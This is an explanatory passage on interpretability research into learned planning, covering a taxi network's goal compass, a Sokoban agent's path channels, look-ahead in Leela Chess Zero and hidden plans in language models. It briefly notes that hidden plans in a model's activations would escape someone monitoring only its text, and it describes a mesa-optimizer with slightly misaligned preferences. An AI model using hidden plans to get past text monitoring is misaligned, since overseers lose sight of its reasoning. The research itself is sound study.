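Beckmann and colleagues propose studying the separate capacities a network uses to represent its environment and act in it, instead of asking whether it has a world model. For the taxi network, these capacities include identifying intersections, representing the streets between them, tracking the taxi's position and favouring legal turns. Another is a "goal compass", activity that represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

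They measured these capacities in networks trained on different kinds of ride:

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with noise | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
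| Rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success with forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The first network is smaller than the other two, so the training rides may not explain every difference between them. Even so, both networks trained on shortest routes have a working compass but hardly any map, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up well for these two networks.

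The list also helps explain changes in performance. A smaller network trained on random walks succeeded in 77.5% of forced detours, compared with 63.1% for the large one, although its internal map was no better. It did better because it lost track of the taxi's position about a third as often. An engineer trying to improve the large network would therefore do better to work on tracking than on the map.

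The list makes networks harder to compare. If one has a good map and a poor compass and another has the reverse, the list doesn't show which is the better model of the world. The list also depends on what researchers think to look for, and on having the right answers to check against. Those answers exist for Manhattan, where the street map is known and every turn has one result, but nobody has a complete description of what a language model or a household robot has to deal with.

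The list also doesn't include planning. The taxi network represents what would follow from different turns, but Beckmann and colleagues explain its choices by the legal turns at the current intersection and the direction of the destination. A taxi can get across most of Manhattan that way without planning a route first.

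## Plans inside a Sokoban agent trained without a model

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a move that looks like progress can make a level impossible to finish, so heading for the goal one move at a time often fails.

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, boxes and targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, and has to get every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good. In the version that AI researchers use, the playable area is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. An agent scores +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount for every step.

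Suppose a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns +1 at once, but the box then plugs the corridor, so the player can never reach the other one. The player has to push the near box out of the way first. An agent that thinks ahead would do this, but so would one with the rule "don't plug a corridor that still has a box in it".

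### A network shaped like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban without giving it any component for predicting the next board. They called it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The network keeps a set of numbers in memory for every square of the board. The version that later researchers analyzed has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square, for a total of 96. Each of these 96 numbers, taken across the whole board, is called a channel, and it can be pictured as a transparent sheet laid over the board with one value on every square.

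To update a square, a layer combines the values on that square and its eight neighbours. The weights for this form a small grid called a kernel, and the network applies the same kernels at every square. The three layers run in order, and this sequence, called a tick, runs three times before each move. Information mostly spreads one square at a time, though a shortcut also shares averages and maximums across the whole board. A final stage uses the memory to score the possible moves, and the memory carries over to the next move.

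Training adjusts all of this to increase the reward, so DRC is model-free. If it contains a world model, the model is implicit.

### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to compute.

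DRC did all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, while a network with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%. But a ResNet, a common kind of deep network with no memory from one move to the next, solved 96%, so a high score on new levels is not strong evidence of planning.

The effect of extra thinking time is more suggestive of planning. Researchers test it by holding the agent still at the start of a level while its network keeps running on the same view of the board. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that they helped more on levels with longer solutions. The agent solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too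 early on those levels.

The agent also gives itself extra time before an irreversible push by sometimes walking in a loop back to where it started, even though every step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more and looped less, but the total number of steps spent on the two stayed the same.

An agent that looked up a stored value for each position would not benefit from extra computing time. However, many calculations besides planning take several rounds. For example, a network that passes information from square to square needs several rounds to detect that a wall divides the board in two. Extra time would help such a network even if it never evaluated future moves.

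### Reading routes from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internals of a DRC agent. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They found the correct answers by watching the rest of each game, and trained linear probes to predict them from the network's activity.

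Most squares never hold a box, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms. Probes given a three-by-three patch of the second layer scored 0.93 or 0.94 for each direction in which a box could go. The same kind of probe scored only 0.40 to 0.42 on the matching patch of the raw board, so the second-layer probes were not simply reading the routes from that part of the board.

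Probes that read just one square of the second layer scored nearly as high, at 0.91 to 0.93. The network therefore stores the plan for each square at the matching place in its memory. The readings usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows over the board.

Bush and colleagues also used probes to look for the plan as an ordered list of the agent's next ten moves. These probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to store where to go from each square, but not when. A researcher who had looked only for a list might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

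The plan also takes time to form. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 games. Over those ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do. The arrows appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from thinking time, which suggests that it uses the time to improve its route.

### Changing the route

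Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the arrows by changing them with the same kind of intervention as in the taxi network. To set a square's arrow to "down", for example, they added the probe's vector for "down" to the activity at that square.

Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs and their rotated and mirrored copies. The agent normally went the short way. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the agent's activations along the short way, and the vector for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

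| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some sets of random directions were much better than others at changing the agent's path, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path can send the agent the other way. Pushing a box along a longer route and still solving the level is harder to do by accident, so the box results at the third layer are the most convincing. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest.

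Another 200 levels resembled the corridor example. The agent solved none of them without thinking time and the vast majority with some. Bush and colleagues could often get the same improvement without thinking time by writing in an arrow that showed either the agent entering the corridor or the near box moving aside. Thinking time therefore probably helps in these levels by letting the agent find that part of the route.

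Ordinary difficult levels are a tougher test because their designers did not build in two convenient routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the arrow for a box in such levels, and the agent pushed the box in the new direction 49.3% of the time. It often ignored changes that would have trapped the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they forced a poor route and then stopped interfering, the agent usually found a better one and followed it.

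### How the network builds a route

These experiments show that the agent has a route and follows it, but not how it forms the route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the route's origin through the weights of one trained DRC network. They later found the same main parts in four others.

The researchers found that they could read most of the network's channels without a probe. On a "push right" channel, a high value on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Of the 96 channels, 20 store routes for boxes, 10 store routes for the agent and 29 combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves from the long-term channel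 to the short-term one.

The network starts a route by placing high values next to boxes and targets, which it can see on the board. Its kernels then extend the route from both ends. If r(x) is the value of the "push right" channel at square x of a corridor, a simplified version of the update is:

new r(x) = f[w × r(x − 1) + w × r(x + 1) + e(x)]

The first term extends the route forwards from the box, and the second extends it backwards from the target. The weight w sets how much of the value passes on, and f keeps the result within limits. The last term, e(x), comes from the board and is positive where a route should start and negative where it should stop, such as at a wall.

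If a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 6, the agent needs to push right from squares 1 to 5. At first, only squares 1 and 5 have high values. After one update, squares 2 and 4 do too, and after another, square 3 does as well, which completes the route. The negative values of e(x) stop the high values from spreading onto the target and beyond.

Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing values from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when something is in the way.

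When a route runs into a wall, the wall's negative value spreads back along the route, because the kernels that extend high values also pass on negative ones. This weakens the route square by square, back to a place where another direction is possible and a new route can grow. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive in one level, the network kept the blocked route and tried to complete it through the wall.

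Two open routes for the same box compete because the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. A small lead for one channel soon shuts off the other. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both channels stayed active.

The network then copies the boxes' routes into the channels for the agent's movement, shifting them by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Another group of channels picks out the move for the agent's current square and passes it to the final stage.

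### Two tests of this account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they carry from one step to the next should do a lot of damage. Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the board. The table shows how far the solve rate fell:

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
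| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 would probably do more damage than erasing 37 even if every channel mattered equally. In that comparison, the path channels still mattered about four times as much.

In the other test, the researchers used the account to repair a failure. The agent, trained on small boards, could also solve one maze-like level at 20 by 20 squares, but not larger versions of it. The researchers saw that its routes faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The simplified update shows why this could happen. If each square passed on 90% of its value, a route would fall to about 21% of its strength after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, and the route would no longer fade.

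Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, and the agent solved the level at 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix that describes the experiment, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) They also had to replace the network's final stage, which only accepts boards of the original size, with a small probe that picks the next move. The repair is good evidence for their account because they chose which weights to change by seeing how the routes failed.

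### Is this a world model?

Part of the DRC network represents what would follow from different actions, as a world model must. In the simplified update, the step from x − 1 to x represents a box moving one square to the right when pushed that way. The kernels for the other directions have matching shifts, and the negative values at walls represent that boxes can't pass through them. In the level with two equally good routes, the network extended both "down, then right" and "right, then down" before it settled on one. It therefore represented where each of two pushes would lead, although the agent could make only one.

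Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only parts of a transition model. To push a box right, for instance, the agent must be able to reach the square on the box's left. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent drops a route that required standing on a square it couldn't reach, but the kernels that extend routes don't explain how it detects that the square is unreachable.

A person can inspect the agent's plan by reading it from the channels, and these readings predict what the agent does. The transition function is harder to read because it is in the weights, so a researcher has to work out what each kernel does.

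DRC's knowledge of the game's rules is also barely separable from its planning. If the rules changed so that a pushed box slid two squares, a programmer could edit that rule in a program that plans with explicit rules and leave the planning method alone. In DRC, someone would have to rewrite kernels that work forwards, backwards and round corners in all four directions. Those kernels also remove blocked routes and help keep good ones stable, so rewriting them would affect how the network plans as well as what it predicts.

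### Does the agent compare its options?

Evaluation has the weakest support of Bush and colleagues' three conditions. Their evidence is mostly pictures of how the arrows changed in levels they had designed for the purpose. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor, a route that would cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, a longer route has replaced it. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then lead one of them to a different target. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the agent predicts what its plans would lead to and corrects them. But the early arrows could also be a rough guess that further calculation overwrites, without any step that evaluates one plan against another.

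In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a step in which the network produces several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't locate a stored value for each plan, and the levels where thinking time helped were not the ones that required more work from a standard search program. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't choose plans this way.

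In later work on the weights, they studied games from 512 levels and found moments when part of a route lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive saved the route 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels, which is good evidence that the network drops routes because they run into obstacles. In the short-term channels, it saved the route only 48.9% of the time, probably because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as suppressing competing routes.

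Another experiment shows how the network chooses between two routes that both work. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partly built routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network took the shorter one. It seems to take whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first, so the agent usually takes them, but this process doesn't require counting steps.

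Whether this counts as planning depends on how much comparison planning requires. The network forms alternative routes and drops those that run into walls. The remaining routes compete, and the outcome determines what the agent does. This is much more than a fixed response to the current board. But the network doesn't appear to calculate the reward each route would bring, as the umbrella agent did when it compared −7 with −1. Instead, it chooses between routes using a shortcut that works because of how they grow.

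Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They note that its learned preferences differ slightly from its training reward, which penalizes every step. Their account is still incomplete. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes its route.

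### How far the convenient design matters

Sokoban suits DRC's structure unusually well. Each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory, and both the game's moves and the network's kernels act only on neighbouring squares. Researchers therefore knew where to look for a plan and could draw what they found on the board. A network that mixed the whole board into one list of numbers might plan just as well but be much harder to interpret.

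Bush and colleagues also tested other designs. A DRC network with nine layers and only one tick per move still had readable routes that affected its behaviour, so the repeated ticks aren't essential. They also found readable routes in a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Its routes for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block and those for the agent up to about the sixteenth, which may mean that it computed the boxes' routes first. But this network also kept a separate place for each square, so it doesn't answer the objection.

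The results were weaker in a simplified version of Pac-Man, in which a DRC agent eats food while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's future path, which had worked in Sokoban, detected little. After some experimenting, Bush and colleagues got better results by probing only for the path over the next 16 steps, but they suspect that this target, too, only roughly matches what the agent represents. They say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is still an open question.

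Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free agents in ForageWorld, a less tidy setting than Sokoban. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, and its layout changes with every game. The agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Its memory is a single list of 512 numbers, with none reserved for particular squares.

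The agents behaved as if they were planning. They explored a new arena in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Agents without a memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Linear probes on a trained agent's memory could predict its position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps ahead.

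Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of long-range planning, but it is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. An agent near the edge of an arena will probably be further in at a later time, so a probe might predict something about its future position from its present position alone. The researchers also measured how far ahead the agents plan by what a probe could decode, but the agents may not use that information. The agents could also choose where to eat using learned values for different kinds of places, without simulating a journey.

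These agents were trained to maximise reward and to report their position relative to their starting point. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position-reporting objective, the probes could no longer predict the agents' positions better than chance. The agents did worse in large arenas but still moved in much the same way. Most of the movement that looked like planning therefore did not depend on a future position that these probes could read.

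## Look-ahead inside a chess network, and moves that ignore it

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally chooses its moves by search. Like MuZero, it uses a neural network to explore a tree of possible continuations, but it uses the real rules of the game. The network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search visits promising moves many times, and the engine plays the move visited most.

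The policy learns from those visits. If 600 of a search's 800 visits go to a knight check, training pushes the policy's probability for that check towards 75%. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that learned from searches by an earlier Leela network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes similar training for BT4, a newer network that imitates recorded search results.

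With the search switched off, the policy still plays well, picking each move in one pass through its layers. A bot using a slightly smaller Leela policy reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above those of most amateurs. BT4 plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

Training has therefore compressed much of what search finds into a single pass. The network could be using many reflexes, each responding to some feature of the present board, or it could be computing some future moves during the pass.

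The network's design helps researchers find out which it is. Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares, and each head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues' version has 15 layers with 24 heads each.

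### The square of a future move

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4 before the knight moves.

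They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They dropped any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, to remove those that simple heuristics could solve. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because they wouldn't know which line to look for in a puzzle it failed. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

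For each puzzle, they slightly altered the board, for example by adding one pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move but the small network's choice barely changed. They then copied activations from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so this would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

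One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for this connection to zero, changing just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%.

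Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for instance, connects squares a knight's move apart. When the researchers stopped the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of its landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests the network uses these heads to compute what the piece could do after it lands.

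Finally, a simple probe on Leela predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, though Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

### Longer lines and a rival explanation

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that all of this is consistent with Leela having learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to depend on whether the rook can reach h4, so activity on h4 would matter even if the network never computed the position after the rook's move.

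The two explanations would predict different behaviour on unfamiliar boards. Suppose a black bishop could drop back to block the rook's check, and this defence never came up in training. A network relying on a stored pattern might still choose the sacrifice, while one that applied general knowledge of bishop moves to the future position could detect the block. The piece-movement heads are some evidence of such general knowledge, but they could also help the network recognise patterns.

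*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the winning side's third and fourth turns. The evidence was weaker for moves further ahead. Probe accuracy fell for later moves and was low for the seventh, though still better than on a random network. Overwriting the fifth move's square had a clear effect in some puzzles and almost none in others.

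Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues found in layer 12 responds most when a player moves a piece to a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player then moves to a different square. It seems to respond this way whether the sequence begins on the first, third or fifth move. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. This head is more general than a memorised combination but still specialised for one kind of tactic.

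To look for comparisons between lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Overwriting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Leela therefore seems to carry information about both lines, and each affects its choice. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and they don't show how Leela compares the two lines. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

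### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from every layer to study puzzles that Leela failed.

Each layer adds contributions to the lists of numbers for the squares and then rescales the result. Simplified, the update is:

new h = rescale(2.34 × h + contribution)

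Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to find out which move the network would choose after layer 9. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling, then passed the result to the network's own policy output, which turned it into probabilities for the legal moves.

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate on the next turn by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows how the probabilities of this move and of a quiet queen move to c8, which loses the game, change across the layers, numbered 0 to 14. It also gives the strength of the moves read from each layer, measured in a tournament by Elo, the usual chess rating.

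| Read after layer | Elo | Winning capture | Quiet queen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 1117 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final output) | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning move is far ahead after layer 12, but the final output ranks the queen move above it. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They used much the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, and required the network to find the rest of the winning line after the first move was played. The network solved 23,601 puzzles under the same filters.

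Such overrides are less common in ordinary samples. The network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues' other figures imply that it overrode the solution in about 450. In that set, 57% of overridden solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solutions the network played.

### Look-ahead in the failed puzzles

Perhaps look-ahead fails in these positions and the earlier layers find the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the overridden puzzles. The final output still gives the correct move some probability, so they could measure whether interfering with look-ahead lowers that probability.

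The pattern was the same as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square was unusually important in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the testable puzzles, overwriting that square lowered the log odds more than nearly all overwrites of random squares did. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the checkmate puzzle, zeroing the single attention weight from the third move's square to the first's reduced the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

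So look-ahead was raising the probability of the right move, but not by enough for the network to play it.

### Are the earlier solutions real?

The network never has to choose a move after layer 12. Its policy output was trained on the result of the last layer, so applying it to an earlier layer's result might produce a "solution" that doesn't function as one within the network.

Several of Sandmann and colleagues' results bear on this objection. Their method has no trained parameters, so it can't have learned to solve puzzles itself. The moves it reads get stronger in deeper layers, and treating the constant terms in the later layers differently barely changed the set of overridden puzzles. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last component of the last layer, where the reading leaves out only one step of the network's calculation. They also found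 overridden puzzles in other Leela networks.

The look-ahead experiments are a stronger answer, because most of them measure changes in the normal final output and don't need the layer-by-layer reading. Sandmann and colleagues combined both methods on 2,068 overridden puzzles in which look-ahead had a measurable effect and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the one look-ahead weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting a similar connection in layer 13 raised this to 44.4%. Zeroing all 4,095 other weights in the look-ahead weight's head displaced the correct move in only 9.8%.

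This shows that many, though not necessarily all, of the earlier solutions depend on look-ahead. In the checkmate puzzle, the winning capture already had 45.7% after layer 0, and early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. A correct move can therefore lead at an early layer for a shallow reason. Sandmann and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds because information about the third move can also travel by other routes.

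The objection is partly right. A middle layer's top move is the one that the information gathered so far would support if later layers added nothing, not a decision that the network later reversed.

### A preference for safe play

The network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of the 8,648 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safety, and measured this with hand-written scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. These scores rate features of a position such as each king's safety and each side's threats.

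For each layer, they calculated how much a feature would change on average if the network chose moves with that layer's probabilities:

average change = Σ (probability of move) × (change the move causes)

If a move with probability 0.6 improves the safety of the player's king by 10 points and one with probability 0.4 reduces it by 5, the average change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

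To test whether this shift causes the failures, they calculated the direction in the network's activations that most increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way on every square:

new h = h − 0.5 × (average length of h) × (that direction, with length 1)

They chose the feature, layer and strength on the general set of 10,000 puzzles. With the change, the network solved 519 more of these puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. They then applied the same setting to the overridden puzzles, leaving out the few that were also in the general set, and the network solved 71.7% of them. Random directions had much less effect on the general set.

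A simpler explanation is that the change makes the network play more aggressively in general, which helps because aggressive moves often solve puzzles. In 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, the first move of the solution was a capture, check or sacrifice. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found.

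Sandmann and colleagues addressed part of this by checking how well each Stockfish feature picks out captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that picked them out better also tended to work better for steering. But three of the four safety-related features worked better than this relationship would lead us to expect, especially the preference for reducing threats. The results are good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but they don't show how the network implements that preference, as Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge.

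### Look-ahead and heuristics in competition

In the checkmate puzzle, Leela represented the winning line but gave more weight to something else and played the queen move. Anyone predicting its move from the look-ahead alone would have wrongly expected the winning capture. The queen move by itself might also have led an observer to conclude that the network had not looked ahead. Changing the Sokoban agent's stored route often changed what the agent did, but in Leela, look-ahead is one of several influences on the move.

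The heuristics that compete with look-ahead are useful on the whole, because safe moves are usually sensible. The final layer overrides some correct solutions from earlier layers, but it still raises the network's rating by about 600 points.

Training didn't favour the overrides, either. On each of the 8,648 puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution. They most likely never came up, so the network applied a preference that works in typical games but fails in these puzzles.

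Restoring the search corrects most of these mistakes. The engine played the right first move in 53.7% of the overridden puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, in 92.0% with 128, and in 99.1% with 2,048. The network's value output helps explain why. Its average estimate of the player's chance of winning rises from 21.6% at the start of an overridden puzzle to 75.6% after the correct move. A search can try the sacrifice and evaluate the resulting board, while the policy has to choose a move from the board before the sacrifice.

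## Whether language models plan towards a later word

Like Leela's policy, a language model makes each choice in one pass through its layers. It takes in the text so far, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If we treat the model as a policy, the text so far is its history and the next token is its action.

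The immediate result of adding a word to a text is easy to predict, because it is always the same text with that word at the end. It is harder to know which continuations the word leaves open. "She is an" can be followed by "accountant" but not by "doctor", so a model has to avoid "an" if the next word is to be "doctor".

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a model plans towards a later word. The last word of the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the last word of the first, so researchers know roughly where the constrained word will come and what it should sound like. A model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when the second line is nearly over, or it could pick a rhyme early and write towards it, and either method might produce the same couplet.

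Many models can also write out a plan before they answer, and anyone can read it. A hidden plan exists only in the model's activations. Safety researchers care about hidden plans because someone who monitors only the text would miss them.

### Information that happens to be useful later

When a transformer processes a token, its attention heads can copy information from its activations at earlier tokens. Probes can sometimes use these activations to predict words several tokens ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, considered two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes information because it will help with a later prediction, even though it doesn't help with the present one. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the information that helps most now also happens to be useful later. For example, a model that represents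 rain in order to complete "she opened her umbrella because it was" may find the same information useful when it later describes her shoes.

Both can arise from ordinary training. Let ℓᵢ be the error in the prediction that the model makes at token i. Later predictions draw on the activations at token i, so training adjusts those activations to reduce a sum:

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + ℓᵢ₊₂ + …

Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" models, in which only ℓᵢ affects the activations at token i. These models can leave breadcrumbs, but their training does not reward pre-caching. If they do much worse than ordinary models on a task, pre-caching must matter for it.

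They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. A small transformer received a series of random numbers x and usually just had to repeat the latest one. Occasionally, with probability p, it had to give this sum over the previous ten numbers instead:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it does better by calculating each one when its number arrives. With p at 0.01, about 90% of the sines were never needed, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The ordinary model calculated them anyway. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

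Myopic training did little harm to the performance of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ordinary text. This result favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a calculation learned because it helps at some tokens also runs at tokens where it doesn't. In a network trained on Othello, circuit sharing and pre-caching both helped the network learn to represent squares that had no effect on the next legal moves. In Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, features that training had shaped for predicting later tokens contributed less to look-ahead than features shaped for predicting the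 next token, which again favours breadcrumbs.

This weakens the case that models form plans they don't use until later. It doesn't rule out planning, though, because a plan can be useful immediately. If a model plans to write "accountant", the plan helps it choose "an" as the next word, so even myopic training would reward the plan.

### Two conditions for a hidden plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a definition that depends on what the information does. A model has a hidden plan for a word if it has an internal representation of that word, or of the concept behind it, that meets two conditions:

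- the representation causes the model to produce the word more than one token later; and
- it also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

They call these forward planning and backward planning. Their definition excludes a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but the model could produce each number by adding two to the previous one.

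The second condition excludes cases where a model represents a later word in advance but that representation does not affect the words in between. When a model reads "the capital of Texas", its activations may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

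A model that meets both conditions has look-ahead, but it doesn't have to compare possible endings, so it may not be planning in the stricter sense.

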